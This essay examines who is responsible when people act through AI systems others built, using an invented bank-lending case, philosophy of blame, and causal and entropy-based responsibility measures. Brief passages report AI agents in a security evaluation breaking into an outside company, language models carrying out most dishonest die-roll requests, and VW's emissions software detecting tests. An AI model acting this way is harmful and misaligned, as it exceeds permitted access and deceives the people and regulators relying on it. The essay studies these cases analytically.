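# People between AI systems and their effects: agency and responsibility when people use systems others designed

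## What does it mean for a person to stand between an AI system and its effects?

AI systems have many of their effects through people, who choose a system, tell it what to do, follow its advice, or monitor it while it runs. Most of these people did not build the system, and they often cannot see how it produces its output. When something goes wrong, it is hard to say whose doing it was. Philosophers approach this problem through older debates about free will and blame, lawyers through the rules on fault and compensation, and computer scientists through work on causation and on how people and machines divide a task.

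In an invented example, a bank licenses a lending model from another firm, which trained it on old loan records. The model scores each application and recommends approving or refusing it. A loan officer sees the recommendation and can override it. Because the old records contain few loans to people in one district, the model scores applicants from there too low, and over several months the bank refuses people who could have repaid.

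A developer builds and trains a system, a deployer puts it to work in a particular setting, and a user instructs it or acts on its output. Here the developer is the firm that trained the model, the deployer is the bank, and the user is the loan officer. The refused applicants bear the effects but have none of these roles.

### Three ways to set up the same model

The bank can put its officer in three different positions without changing the model. In the first, the person instructs and the system acts. She tells it to screen the week's applications against the bank's lending rules, and it does so and sends the letters. In the second, the system advises and the person acts. She reads "refuse" on her screen and decides whether to sign the refusal. In the third, the system acts unless the person stops it. Refusals go out at six every evening, and she has until then to pull any that look wrong.

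We can tell these arrangements apart by imagining that the officer is off sick. Under the first, nobody gives the instruction and nothing starts. Under the second, the files pile up on her desk, and under the third, the letters go out at six as usual.

All three arrangements depend on the same earlier decisions. The developer picked the training records and decided whether to check the model's errors in each district before selling it. The bank decided to license the model, set the score below which an applicant counts as a bad risk, and fixed how many files an officer must process in a day. The bank also chose which of the three arrangements to use.

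Engineers have graded automation since Sheridan and Verplank drew up a ten-level scale for remote-controlled undersea work, according to the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's own AI agents by risk. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels for AI agents (software that takes actions in some environment, such as a web browser) by the user's role. An operator directs the work and calls on the agent when she wants it. A collaborator plans and works alongside the agent. A consultant gives feedback while the agent leads, an approver gives permission in certain risky situations, and an observer only monitors.

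These roles are ranked by how involved the user is, while the three arrangements differ in who acts last before the effect, so the two classifications do not match exactly. An approver, for example, falls under two arrangements. The system in effect advises her on the files it flags, since none of them leaves until she agrees, but it acts on the others without her approval.

The main claim of Feng and colleagues is that developers decide how much autonomy a system has, meaning the extent to which it runs without its user's involvement. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every step, and a crude one has a lot if it runs unattended. So somebody chose to let the lending letters go out without a human reading them, and the quality of the lending model cannot by itself explain why that happened.

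### Agency

Agency here means the capacity to set goals, choose means and act on them, and it comes in degrees. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, anything that changes something else has agency in a very broad sense, but philosophers usually keep the word for intentional action. Johnson and Verdicchio (2018), in *AI, agency and responsibility*, illustrate the difference with an alarm clock. A person who tells you it is time to go and a clock that rings can both get you to leave, but only the person can earn praise for remembering.

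Their main example is the Volkswagen emissions fraud. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency discovered that software in VW's diesel cars could detect an emissions test. The software turned the pollution controls on for the test and off on the road, where emissions rose to as much as 40 times the legal limit. The fraud would have been impossible without the software, but Johnson and Verdicchio know of nobody who held the software responsible. People argued about the responsibility of the engineers and the managers. The engineers allegedly wrote the code because they did not want to tell their superiors that the engines could not pass. The managers had set the targets and built a company in which engineers feared the consequences of failure.

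Johnson and Verdicchio use "triadic agency" for the combination of user, designer and artifact that together produce an outcome, though only the humans can be responsible for it. By "user" they mean whoever commissions the artifact, which was top management at VW and would be the bank in the lending case. The loan officer fits none of the three roles, since she neither commissioned the model nor built it. But she handles its output, and most of the hard questions are about her.

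Whether the lending model has agency in the narrow sense depends partly on definitions. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, report that "agent" still has no standard definition in AI research, and they split the idea into five dimensions, including autonomy and goal-directed behaviour. Feng and colleagues allow a system "intentions" in a loose sense, as an impetus to act, while Johnson and Verdicchio think talk of a program's intentions is only a metaphor. A model that turns an application into a score has little agency on any of these accounts. It can still have a great deal of autonomy, like the agent Feng and colleagues imagine, which can use only a calculator but runs all day in the background with nobody watching.

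### Four meanings of "responsible"

If the refused applicants ask who was responsible, they may mean four different things.

They may be asking about causes. Causal responsibility is how far an outcome depended on what someone or something did, with no judgement of fault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of a person who flips a switch and sets off an explosion that they had no reason to expect. They caused the explosion, but it is doubtful that they deserve blame. In the bank case, everyone involved has some causal responsibility, and so does the model. At least some of the refused applicants would have got their loans if the developer had tested by district, if the bank had watched its refusal rates, or if the officer had overridden the recommendation. Causal models can quantify this kind of dependence.

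Blameworthiness means deserving blame, and on the ordinary view a model cannot deserve it. Some philosophers therefore worry about harms for which nobody is to blame. Which of the people in the example are blameworthy depends on details not yet given. A developer who knew that the model did badly on sparse records and sold it without disclosing this is blameworthy. So is a manager who ignored the complaints, or an officer who noticed that she had been turning away people from one district all week and kept signing the decisions.

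Answerability is owing others an explanation and a correction. Here it falls mainly on the bank, which made the lending decisions and can reopen the files. The officer may be the one who picks up the phone, but she cannot explain a score that she had no part in producing. The developer, for its part, owes the bank an account of the model. A manager who joins after the last refusal is answerable to the applicants from her first day and is not to blame for anything. (Some philosophers use the word more narrowly. For David Shoemaker, answerability concerns the judgements that lay behind a person's act.)

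A person or company is liable when the law can make them pay or punish them, and they can be liable without being to blame. If the law made lenders strictly liable for discriminatory refusals, the bank would have to pay even if nobody there could have known about the error. The licence contract might then let the bank recover the money from the developer.

People often defend one of these with an argument that only supports another. Johnson and Verdicchio say that responsibility belongs with humans because it is a way to get people to behave well, so it should rest on those who can prevent the next mishap. This is a good reason to make the bank and the developer answerable, but it is weaker as a theory of who deserves blame. Critics of such forward-looking theories object that blaming someone can be useful even when that person is innocent, and loan officers are exposed to this because they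 are easy to blame.

### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually hold that a person is to blame for an act only if she had enough control over it and knew enough about what she was doing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), the usual view is that each condition is necessary and the two together are sufficient, though some philosophers treat the knowledge condition as part of the control condition.

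An override button may give a person little real control. On an influential account by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, a person controls an act when it comes from a way of deciding that is her own and that responds to reasons. A bank officer who has ninety seconds per file and signs whatever the screen shows has an override button, but nothing in an applicant's file would have led her to use it. She has at least a partial excuse if the bank set that pace and she could not change it, but none if she had all afternoon and didn't bother to check the files.

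A person can also have control in this sense when she cannot change the outcome. Suppose the bank's software silently reverses every override, and an officer who does not know this refuses an applicant because she dislikes his district. The refusal would have gone out whatever she did. In Harry Frankfurt's 1969 examples, a second person stands ready to interfere with a man's deliberation and make him do a certain act, but never has to, because the man does it for his own reasons. Frankfurt concluded that people can be responsible even when they could not have done otherwise. Critics doubt that his examples remove every alternative. The officer is an easier case, since she could at least have pressed the override button, and it is hard to see her as innocent.

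In the standard example about knowledge, John presses a wall button that starts a treadmill. Mary is standing on it, and she falls and breaks an arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, blame seems inappropriate, at least at first. Philosophers have proposed that to be blameworthy he would need to be aware of four things: what he is doing, its moral significance, its possible consequences, and that he could do something else instead, though they disagree about the last. The loan officer always knows that she is refusing an application, but she may not know that the applicant is qualified, which is what makes the refusal wrong.

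Philosophers disagree about how specific her foresight must be. Some require that she foresaw the very kind of harm that occurred. Others require only that she knew someone might come to harm. On that view, a general awareness that the model makes mistakes would count against her, and against nearly everyone else who uses AI advice at work. People may also not know what alternatives they have. Shome and colleagues, in a 2026 study cited by Lassiter and Bent, found that some users of AI agents misunderstood when they needed to take over.

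Suppose a training course in the spring warned the officer about thin records, but by autumn the warning is no longer on her mind. Philosophers who think blame requires a conscious belief at the moment of acting would in principle excuse her. Their opponents reply that people could then escape blame by not thinking about what they do.

Ignorance is usually no excuse when it is the person's own fault. Holly Smith coined the term "benighting act" for the earlier act or omission that leaves someone ignorant. John, for example, might have thrown away the manual unread. In the bank case, the officer may have skipped the course, the developer may never have tested by district, and the bank may never have compared its refusal rates. The last two look worse to me than the first, since the developer or the bank could have found the error with a simple tally, while the officer only ever saw one file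 at a time.

Michael Zimmerman and others have used this line of thought to argue that people deserve far less blame than we normally assume. On their view, the officer is to blame for skipping the course only if she knew at the time that it was wrong, or if her ignorance resulted from an earlier act for which she was to blame. The same condition applies to that earlier act, and so on back, so nobody is to blame unless the chain ends in someone knowingly doing wrong. Others reply that it is enough that she could reasonably have found out. This dispute matters a lot for AI systems because, in a case like the bank's, quite possibly nobody knew that any particular refusal was wrong.

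### Blame is not a fixed sum

Philosophers use the term "pie fallacy" for the mistake of assuming that every harm comes with a fixed amount of responsibility, so that assigning more to one person leaves less for the rest. Assigning 60 percent of the responsibility to the developer, 30 percent to the bank and 10 percent to the officer relies on this assumption.

A person is not less to blame just because others are to blame too. Suppose a credit manager also reviews every file separately, and a refusal from either her or the officer is final. Both refuse a good applicant because they dislike the district, and either refusal would have been enough. If they were dividing a fixed amount of blame, each would deserve half of what she would have deserved alone, and with ten such reviewers each would deserve a tenth. But the officer did exactly what she would have done alone, for the same reason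 and with the same knowledge, so she is fully to blame. The same is true of the manager.

The same holds for faults further upstream. In one version of the story an engineer rigged the model against the district, and in another an innocent gap in the records caused the low scores. The officer sees the same screen and knows the same things in both, so her conduct is no better in the first version, though the applicants can also be angry with the engineer.

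The matter is less clear when neither contribution would have been enough alone, for instance when a refusal needs both a low score and a signature. Some philosophers hold that each contributor is then only a partial cause and to that extent less responsible for the outcome. Others disagree. But if the person who signs is less responsible, that is because of how much her own act contributed, and the reduction would be the same if the other contributor were a storm or a software bug. She may still be just as blameworthy for what she was willing to do.

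A loan officer is not excused simply because the model recommended her decision. She has an excuse when the recommendation, or the way the bank presented it, weakened her control or her knowledge, for example because the screen hid the applicant's repayment record. Compensation differs from blame because, on the usual view, the payments should add up to what the applicant lost, so any amount the developer pays reduces what the bank owes. Perhaps the habit of dividing up blame comes from dividing up compensation in this way.

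Two questions about the officer are still open. The first is what she contributed to the outcome, including whether the refusals would have gone out without her and how much depended on her signature. The second is what influenced her choice, which could be the score, the wording on the screen, the daily quota, or months of recommendations that had seemed fine. Answering one question doesn't answer the other. When the system only advises, every refusal depends on her signature, but she may sign almost automatically. When it acts unless she stops it, she may read a file carefully and make up her own mind after the refusal has already gone out.

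## What does a person still decide when others designed the system?

Before an application reaches the loan officer, the developer and the bank have made most of the decisions that affect what she sees. How much of a refusal is her doing depends first on what they left her to decide.

### Five choices behind one output

In *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, Hilbert (2026) sorts the human choices behind an AI output into five layers: the objective, the training, the deployment, the user's instruction, and the care people take once the system is running. Hilbert is a communication researcher who has given expert testimony in lawsuits over social media algorithms and AI, and he wants courts to be able to trace responsibility from layer to layer.

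The objective is the quantity that training pushes up or down. The lending developer can't measure trustworthiness, so it might train the model to predict whether a borrower missed a payment within two years. Hilbert illustrates how much this choice matters with a health tool meant to direct extra care to patients. Its designers trained it on past healthcare costs instead of need, so Black patients had less access to the extra care, though they were sicker. A hospital that buys such a tool can ignore the scores, but it can't make them measure need.

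Next, the developer picks the training data and the design of the model. For a chatbot, people also rate its answers, and more training makes the highly rated kind more likely. Several firms may share this work. Hilbert describes a chain in which one company supplies the data, a second trains a general model, a third adapts it and a fourth puts it to use. The bank can test the finished model and, if the licence allows, perhaps train it further on its own loans, but it can't add loans that nobody made in that district twenty years ago.

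The bank then decides who will use the model, on which applications, and with what cutoff and warnings. With a chatbot, the deployer also writes a system prompt, standing instructions that the user normally can't see. The officer has no say in the cutoff. If the bank set it badly, she can only compensate file by file, and she may not know that she needs to.

The user decides what instruction to give, but systems vary a lot in how much room they leave her. Someone writing to a chatbot can ask for nearly anything, while the loan officer only enters a file number. Even the chatbot user's request is only part of what determines the answer. According to *How to Count AIs* (2026), which deals with liability for AI agents, the model also receives the provider's system prompt, stored memories and instructions for using tools, and it interprets her request in light of these and its training. Two people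 could therefore type the same sentence into two products and get different answers for reasons neither of them chose.

Hilbert assigns the last layer, monitoring for failures and correcting them, mainly to users and operators. Developers have a part in it too. According to *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026), a developer can keep shaping an assistant while people are using it, and the party that monitors and revises a system need not be the one that trained it. Monitoring is the only layer that can change the others. The bank can move the cutoff and the developer can retrain the model, but these changes help only later applicants.

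That leaves the officer with one decision, which is whether to refuse on the basis of this low score. Phrases like "AI makes a decision" blur the difference between producing an output and deciding to use it, according to Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability*.

### Rules that nobody wrote

Suppose the bank had used an old-fashioned program instead. A programmer would have typed a rule such as "refuse if monthly debt payments exceed 40 percent of income". An applicant could find out the reason for a refusal, because somebody chose the 40 percent limit and could change it. The software in VW's diesel cars also followed written rules, and an engineer wrote the code that recognised an emissions test.

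In machine learning, people supply the data and the goal, and the computer works out the algorithm. Training a lending model might start with roughly arbitrary numbers, called parameters. The computer uses them to predict whether past borrowers repaid, measures the error, and adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce it. After many rounds, the parameters can be used to score applicants, though no person chose their values. If applicants from one district get low scores, the code may never mention that district. The low scores come from applying an error measure that somebody chose for good reasons to records in which the district rarely appears.

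Large hand-written programs also do things that no programmer expected, so the difference between them and learned models is easy to exaggerate. But that behaviour comes from rules that people wrote, and a programmer can in principle find the faulty rule and fix it. With a learned model, the developer usually has to change the data or the objective, train again, and check whether the behaviour has gone.

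Developers sometimes leave out human rules on purpose. DeepMind's developers gave their program AlphaZero the goal of winning at chess and Go but left it to learn how by playing against itself. According to *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2026), they argued that it played better as they removed human input, and it made entirely new moves.

Hilbert claims that the chain of human intention never breaks in any current system. Someone always chose the objective, and when one model supplies the training signal for another, a person set up that arrangement. He thinks the chain would break only if a system could replace its objective with one that didn't derive from any human input. He compares a language model to a die with an enormous number of sides. The maker of a one-sided die knows how it will land, but the maker of a fair six-sided die chooses only the odds. If rolling the same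 number five times in a row would do damage, the maker should know this and warn buyers. After a clear warning, the responsibility may shift to whoever keeps rolling.

The comparison with a die maker assumes that AI developers know more than they do, since a die maker can calculate the odds. According to *How to Count AIs*, an AI agent's goals are generalisations from its training data, rewards, prompts and surroundings, and even in the best case no human will know those goals precisely. Harms can also be hard to trace to a specific design choice, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and Hilbert lists this difficulty among the problems his framework leaves open.

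These claims are compatible, because Hilbert's is about where behaviour comes from and the others are about what anyone knows. His chain is a good guide to who should answer for an output, but a weaker guide to blame, because someone can choose an objective without foreseeing the results. Hilbert answers that people need only have been able to foresee the category of harm. This works well for the lending model, since anyone who sells such models should know that they do badly on sparse records. It works less well for more open-ended systems, because the categories of harm become very broad, and a forecast such as "it might do something illegal" is not very informative.

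### Goals and means

Chai and Railton write that people usually give an AI agent an end goal and some constraints, and the agent works out the means. A driverless taxi would be useless if the passenger had to specify every action, and it has to avoid accidents faster than it could consult anyone. They add that, for now, people mostly set the goals, and the system chooses only sub-goals and plans.

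Whether something is a goal or a means depends on whose position we take, though. The bank's goal is profit, and lending to people who will repay is a means to it. For the developer, predicting repayment is the goal. Someone who sets a goal at one level leaves everything below it, which can be a lot, to other people or systems. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) allows that an agent's objective may come partly from the developer and partly from the user, so a person may not be the only one setting the goal even at her own level.

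Researchers who work with AI agents report a similar division. In a survey of research tasks in *Atria Dawn* (2026), people decided the goal, while agents generated most of the options and produced nearly all of the code and text. In 447 of the 588 tasks that ran into a difficulty, a person helped get the work moving again, for instance by supplying context or changing the method. The survey also suggests that each human judgement now guides more agent actions than before, which makes a careless one more harmful. In interviews for *Atlas* (2026), 12 researchers and engineers who used coding agents daily or nearly so said that written plans did not fully specify the choices agents made along the way.

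Hilbert holds that when a system serves someone's goal by means they never considered, their responsibility for setting that goal deepens. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models. People had set the task, but no one chose the break-in as a way to do it. OpenAI later called the incident a "warning shot", according to The Straits Times' *When AI agents go rogue, who’s to blame?*.

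People can limit the means a system uses by stating constraints, but they only state the ones that occur to them. This rarely matters between humans, because an employee asked to increase sales knows not to rob customers. How far a person can rely on a system to infer unstated constraints depends partly on its developer, so Hilbert's "deepening" seems to apply more to developers and to people running risky tests than to an ordinary user who asked for something harmless.

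### Who introduced each requirement

*I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026) presents CoTrace, a method for estimating how much of a goal comes from the user and how much the system fills in. A language model reads the log of a conversation and identifies what the two parties are trying to produce, such as a one-day itinerary for Manhattan. It splits this into requirements small enough to check one at a time, such as a rest stop after lunch. It then finds the messages that introduced or changed each requirement, and those that led to it indirectly, as when the AI's draft makes the user notice that something is missing. The model scores how strongly each message influenced the requirement, and a party's contribution is the sum of the scores for its messages. CoTrace totals contributions to shaping a goal separately from contributions to carrying it out. In a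 manual check on sample dialogues, its labels were right more than 90 percent of the time.

Kim and colleagues analyzed 638 logs of people using chatbots for writing, programming, data analysis and planning. The chatbots accounted for 96 to 99 percent of the execution but only 11 to 26 percent of the goal shaping, depending on the task. They rarely shaped the overall aim, but contributed more to sub-goals and most to individual requirements. In data analysis, they eventually introduced more requirements than the users did. Some of the users' own requirements were also partly prompted by the chatbots, and in a small sample, 60 percent followed a draft or other material that a chatbot had produced.

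An assistant sets a much larger share of the requirements when the request is vague. In simulated sessions, where another language model played the user, the assistant introduced about 31 percent of the requirements. This rose to about 70 percent when the simulated user gave only loose hints. In one session the user mentioned two topics that might be worth including in a related-work section, and the assistant decided, among other things, that the section had to be a single flowing narrative without subheadings. The number of requirements the assistant added had practically no correlation with the quality of the result.

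Autonomous agents introduced far fewer requirements than chatbots did, for example about 6 percent against 47 percent in data analysis. Kim and colleagues conclude that agents take less initiative in shaping goals. But CoTrace relies on what the parties write and do in the log, and agents often acted without announcing a plan. When the researchers made simulated agents send a message before each use of a tool, the agents' share rose from 24.5 to 42.9 percent. Part of the gap may therefore be choices that agents made without stating them as requirements. If so, a user who works with an agent could look more in charge on this measure while knowing less about what was decided.

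The researchers also showed ten people an analysis of their own trip-planning session with a chatbot. Nine said it made them notice something they had missed. One was surprised by how many decisions the tool made without being asked, and another agreed with the final plan but said "I didn't necessarily make the micro decisions". On average, they lowered the rating of their own part in carrying out the work by 1.8 points on a five-point scale. Their ratings of who had shaped the goals moved in both directions, and on average they gave the AI slightly less credit than before. So they had misjudged their part, but had not consistently overrated it. Ten frequent AI users is a very small group, and the scores they were shown may have swayed them.

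Knowing who introduced what doesn't determine what should happen as a result. Kim and colleagues had two graduate students review the same logs of students using a chatbot for an assignment. One reviewer gave a student a score of 0, while the other kept that student's original 100.

### Cheating by delegation

People usually don't mind when a system fills in details, but sometimes the missing detail is one they would rather not write down. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues suspected that people who would not lie themselves might let a machine lie for them if they never had to spell out the lie.

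They used a standard test of honesty. Participants saw ten die rolls and reported each one, and they earned one cent for reporting a 1, two cents for a 2, and so on up to six. The rolls in the experiment added up to 35, so an honest person earned 35 cents and someone who reported ten sixes earned 60. One group of participants reported the rolls themselves. The others left it to a simple program, which they could instruct in one of three ways:

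- Some wrote rules, stating for each possible roll which number the program should report.
- Some chose training data, picking one of three sets of example reports (honest, somewhat inflated, or all sixes).
- Some set a goal on a dial with seven positions from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

About 95 percent of people were honest when they reported for themselves. When they delegated, this fell to about 75 percent with rules, 50 percent with training data and 15 percent with the dial. In a second experiment, people could choose whether to delegate, and the figures for those who did were nearly the same.

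These numbers fit the idea that vagueness lets people get a dishonest result without asking for it. But honesty fell by 20 points even with the rules, which Köbis and colleagues had not expected, and telling a program to report a 6 when the die shows a 1 is not vague. Something about delegating seems to matter even when the instruction is explicit.

The dial may also exaggerate the effect. Only one of its seven positions counted as honest, so a person who set it at random would count as honest about 14 percent of the time, close to the 15 percent the researchers found. People presumably didn't choose at random, but someone who put the dial in the middle may have meant "be sensible" and not "lie a little". The main results held when the researchers looked at the reported numbers instead of the categories, but this doesn't remove the worry, because a middle position inflates the reports by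 design.

A third experiment tested this more directly. After watching videos of a machine carrying out honest and dishonest instructions, 390 people wrote their own instructions in plain English, which let them be as vague as they liked. By their own account, about 25 percent of the instructions asked for cheating, about the same share as with explicit rules, but outside raters put the figure at 40 percent. People asked for no more cheating from a machine than from a human, although they asked the machine for slightly more in a later version with a tax on earnings.

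So the chance to be vague isn't enough. The training data and the dial both offer a ready-made dishonest option, while someone writing in plain English has to think up the hint. Perhaps picking a lie from a menu is easier than composing one. An experiment could separate the two explanations by offering a menu of blunt instructions, including "always report a six". Köbis and colleagues also asked participants about guilt and responsibility, to see whether delegation made cheating feel less bad, but found no clear pattern in the answers.

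People who turned the dial to "maximize profit" probably did ask for a lie. The die rolls were fixed, so lying was the only way to earn more, and choosing the goal amounted to choosing the means. Outside the laboratory there are usually many ways to reach a goal, and a person may not know which one the system will take. One example in the paper is ride-hailing software that was told to maximise profit and urged drivers to move elsewhere to create artificial price surges. A manager who set that goal could have had ordinary efficiency in mind, or could have been careful not to ask how the software would reach it.

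Köbis and colleagues then passed the instructions on to human and machine agents. Across the die-roll and tax experiments, human agents carried out only about 25 to 40 percent of the requests for full cheating, even though they earned more by complying. Four language models carried out about 95 percent in the die-roll task and about 60 percent in the tax task. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and current models may comply at different rates. But the comparison shows that a person who delegates to a machine loses, or gets rid of, a human agent's own decision about whether to carry out a dishonest request.

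A deployer can try to make a model refuse to help users cheat. A general reminder about fairness and integrity had little effect on three of the four models. An explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, added automatically to the end of the user's request, worked best, but someone has to anticipate each way of cheating and write a ban for it.

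## How much difference does the person make, and can it be measured?

The simplest way to find out what the loan officer contributed to a refusal is to ask whether her approval would have got the applicant the loan. If so, her decision made the difference. Courts use this reasoning, known as the "but-for" test, in tort cases, where one person claims compensation from another for a harm. Under the test, an act caused an injury if the injury would not have happened without the act. When the bank's software only advises, every refusal the officer signs meets this test.

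The but-for test fails when two causes were each enough to produce the outcome. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) gives the example of an arsonist who drops a match in a forest that is also struck by lightning, where either alone would have started the fire. The forest would have burned without the match, and also without the lightning, so by this test neither caused the fire. The same problem arises at the bank when the officer's refusal and the credit manager's are each final, because each can truthfully say that the other's refusal was enough.

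Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and shatters it. Suzy plainly broke the bottle, even though Billy's rock would have shattered it a moment later. Automation makes cases like this common. Say a bank's software sends out refusals at six every evening and has already marked an applicant for refusal. At noon, a bank officer refuses him by hand because she dislikes his district. She is the one who refused him, although her decision changed only the time of the letter.

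### Structural causal models

Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl handle such cases with structural causal models, which are sets of variables with equations for how they depend on one another. The forest fire needs three variables (lightning, match and fire), each of which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If either cause is enough, the equation is fire = max(lightning, match). If the wood is so wet that it takes both, the equation is fire = min(lightning, match).

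We can use these equations to evaluate counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened had something been different. To find out what would have happened without the match, we set match to 0, leave the other equations alone and recalculate. The equations run only from causes to effects, so if a volcano sets the forest on fire, it doesn't follow that anyone dropped a match.

On Halpern and Pearl's definition, an event can be a cause even if it made no difference in the actual circumstances, as long as the outcome would depend on it after certain changes to the other variables. The match is a cause because the fire depends on it once we remove the lightning. The definition limits these changes in a way that rules out Billy's throw. His throw would have to break the bottle even when we hold fixed the fact that his rock never hit it, and it can't. By the same reasoning, the officer's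 refusal at noon caused the letter, and the software's instruction for six o'clock did not.

This answer depends on the model having a variable for whether Billy's rock hits the bottle. A cruder model, with variables only for the two throws and the bottle breaking, doesn't distinguish Suzy's throw from Billy's, so both count as causes. Halpern accepts that the definition only establishes what is a cause in a given model, and that there may be no single right model. In a model with no variable for smoking, smoking can't be the cause of a man's lung cancer. The modeller also decides what to treat as background. People investigating a forest fire normally treat oxygen as background, but they might not for a fire on Mount Everest.

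After a bad refusal, the bank could draw up a model with the officer's decision as the only variable and the software, the cutoff and the daily quota as background, which would make her the only possible cause. Halpern thinks having to argue about which model fits the world better is an advantage of the approach, since people already do this in legal disputes. He has a point, because anyone who sees the model can also see what it omits. But in a dispute about an AI system, often only the deployer or the developer will know enough to draw up the model.

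### Counting the changes

So far, we have treated causation as all or nothing. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) defines a degree of responsibility between 0 and 1. If k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on the act, the degree of responsibility is 1/(k+1). Anything that isn't a cause gets 0.

Suppose Mr B beats Mr G by 11 votes to 0. No single vote changes the result, but if five voters had switched to Mr G, the result would have been 6–5 and any one of the remaining six could have reversed it. So k is 5, and each voter has a degree of responsibility of 1/6. If Mr B had won 6–5, each of his six voters would have a degree of 1, and the five who voted for Mr G would have 0. In the forest fire example, the match and the lightning each have a degree of 1/2 if either was enough to start the fire, and 1 if the fire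 needed both.

These degrees are not shares of a total, since the six winning voters have 1 each. The officer and the credit manager have 1/2 each, and ten such reviewers would have 1/10 each. Each reviewer can still be fully to blame, so a degree of 1/10 can't mean a tenth of the blame.

The result also depends on how the modeller defines the variables. Halpern imagines two voters who both support Mr B, one with 8 votes and the other with 3. If they can't split their votes, only the larger voter is a cause of the victory. If they can, the smaller voter has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, and would have the same degree with a single vote alongside a block of 1,000.

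Banks could run into this with software. Suppose three programs and the officer each judge an application, two refusals are enough to reject it, and all four refuse. The officer's refusal would become decisive if two of the programs changed their verdicts, so her degree of responsibility is 1/3. But if the three programs are copies of one model, they always agree. If they all refuse, her refusal is unnecessary, and if none does, hers isn't enough, so her degree is 0. The record would show four refusals in both cases.

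Halpern admits that the definition is naive and suggests alternatives. The degree could fall faster as k grows, for example as 1/2^k, or the modeller could give some variables more weight than others. He also considers counting how many different changes would make an act decisive. By that measure, the voter with 3 votes gets 3/8, because only three of the eight ways the larger voter could move votes to Mr G would make the 3-vote block decisive. Some evidence suggests that ordinary people assign responsibility in roughly these ways, but how they judge humans and machines together is a separate question.

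Chockler and Halpern also define a degree of blame, which takes into account what a person knew. It is the person's degree of responsibility averaged over the situations they considered possible before acting. For example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, knowing that one of them has live bullets and the rest have blanks, but not which one has the live bullets. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

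For the officer, the harm to consider is the refusal of someone who would have repaid. Her signature was decisive, so her responsibility for this harm is 1 if the applicant would have repaid and 0 if he wouldn't have. If she thought that one in fifty low-scoring applicants would have repaid, her degree of blame is 0.02. If the training course she skipped would have taught her that the figure for this district is three in ten, her degree of blame is 0.3 relative to what she should have known. The formula works with either figure, so the choice between them has to be made on other grounds. Chockler and Halpern discuss a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure, and they point out that a court may care more about what he should have known than about what he knew. Philosophers disagree about the same choice when they debate when ignorance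 excuses.

They also acknowledge that their definitions leave out intentions and the person's alternatives. They accept that President Truman was partly responsible for the deaths in Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but deciding whether he acted wrongly would require looking at his alternatives and their likely results. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) adds that the definitions ignore utility, meaning how good or bad the possible outcomes are.

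### The officer's share over many cases

Chockler and Halpern's measure applies to a single event whose facts are known. An engineer designing a system would like to know how much its operator will contribute on average over thousands of future cases. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) introduces a measure of this based on information theory. The measure uses entropy, the amount of uncertainty about something, measured in bits. A decision equally likely to go either way has an entropy of one bit, and one that always goes the same way has an entropy of zero.

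The person's share is the uncertainty that remains about the outcome once we know everything the machine did, divided by the total uncertainty about the outcome. When the person has the final word, as the officer does when she signs, this becomes:

share = H(decision given recommendation) / H(decision)

H is entropy. Suppose the lending model recommends refusal for half of the applications, and the officer follows 95 percent of each kind of recommendation. Her own decisions then also split evenly, so the total entropy is one bit. The uncertainty that remains once we know the recommendation is −(0.95 × log₂ 0.95 + 0.05 × log₂ 0.05), or about 0.29 bits, so her share is about 29 percent. This is much larger than her 5 percent departure rate because entropy rises steeply when departures are rare. One departure in a hundred gives a share of 8 percent, and one in ten gives 47 percent.

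Douer and Meyer applied the measure to a simplified weapon system in which a machine classifies each object as a target or a non-target and an operator decides whether to fire. They assumed that the operator is rational, knows how reliable the machine is, and has a separate source of information about the object. Such an operator relies on the machine in proportion to its quality. Her share was below 20 percent when the machine was more than twice as good as she was at telling targets from other objects, and close to 0 when it was three times as good. When the two were equally good, her share was 40 to 60 percent if both were accurate and 60 to 80 percent if both were poor, because a poor machine gives her little reason to change her mind.

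Her share also rose when she and the machine's designers valued the outcomes differently. With a machine three times as good as she was, her share was under 10 percent if they agreed. It rose to between 40 and 50 percent if their thresholds for firing differed by a factor of more than ten, for instance because she was much more worried about killing civilians.

Douer and Meyer conclude that a rule requiring a human in the loop does not guarantee that the human will have much influence. I think they are right, but their model ignores time. As a result, it gives the operator the same share of influence whether the weapon fires only with her approval or fires unless she stops it. In the bank, if the officer is off sick, a system that needs approval would wait, while one that acts unless stopped would go ahead.

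A more basic weakness appears if we drop the assumption that the person uses her information well. The table gives the share for five officers. For each officer, half the recommendations are to approve and half are to refuse.

| How the officer decides | Her share |
|---|---|
| Signs whatever the screen shows | 0% |
| Always does the opposite of what the screen shows | 0% |
| Follows the screen 95% of the time | 29% |
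| Reads every file, never looks at the screen, and agrees with it 95% of the time | 29% |
| Tosses a coin | 100% |

The coin-tosser scores 100 percent because the recommendation doesn't help predict what she will do. So the measure detects whether a person's decisions are statistically independent of the machine's output, and a person can be independent without exercising any judgement. The officer who reads every file exercises a lot of judgement, and the bank could switch off the model without changing any of her decisions. But she scores only 29 percent because she and the model are usually right about the same applicants.

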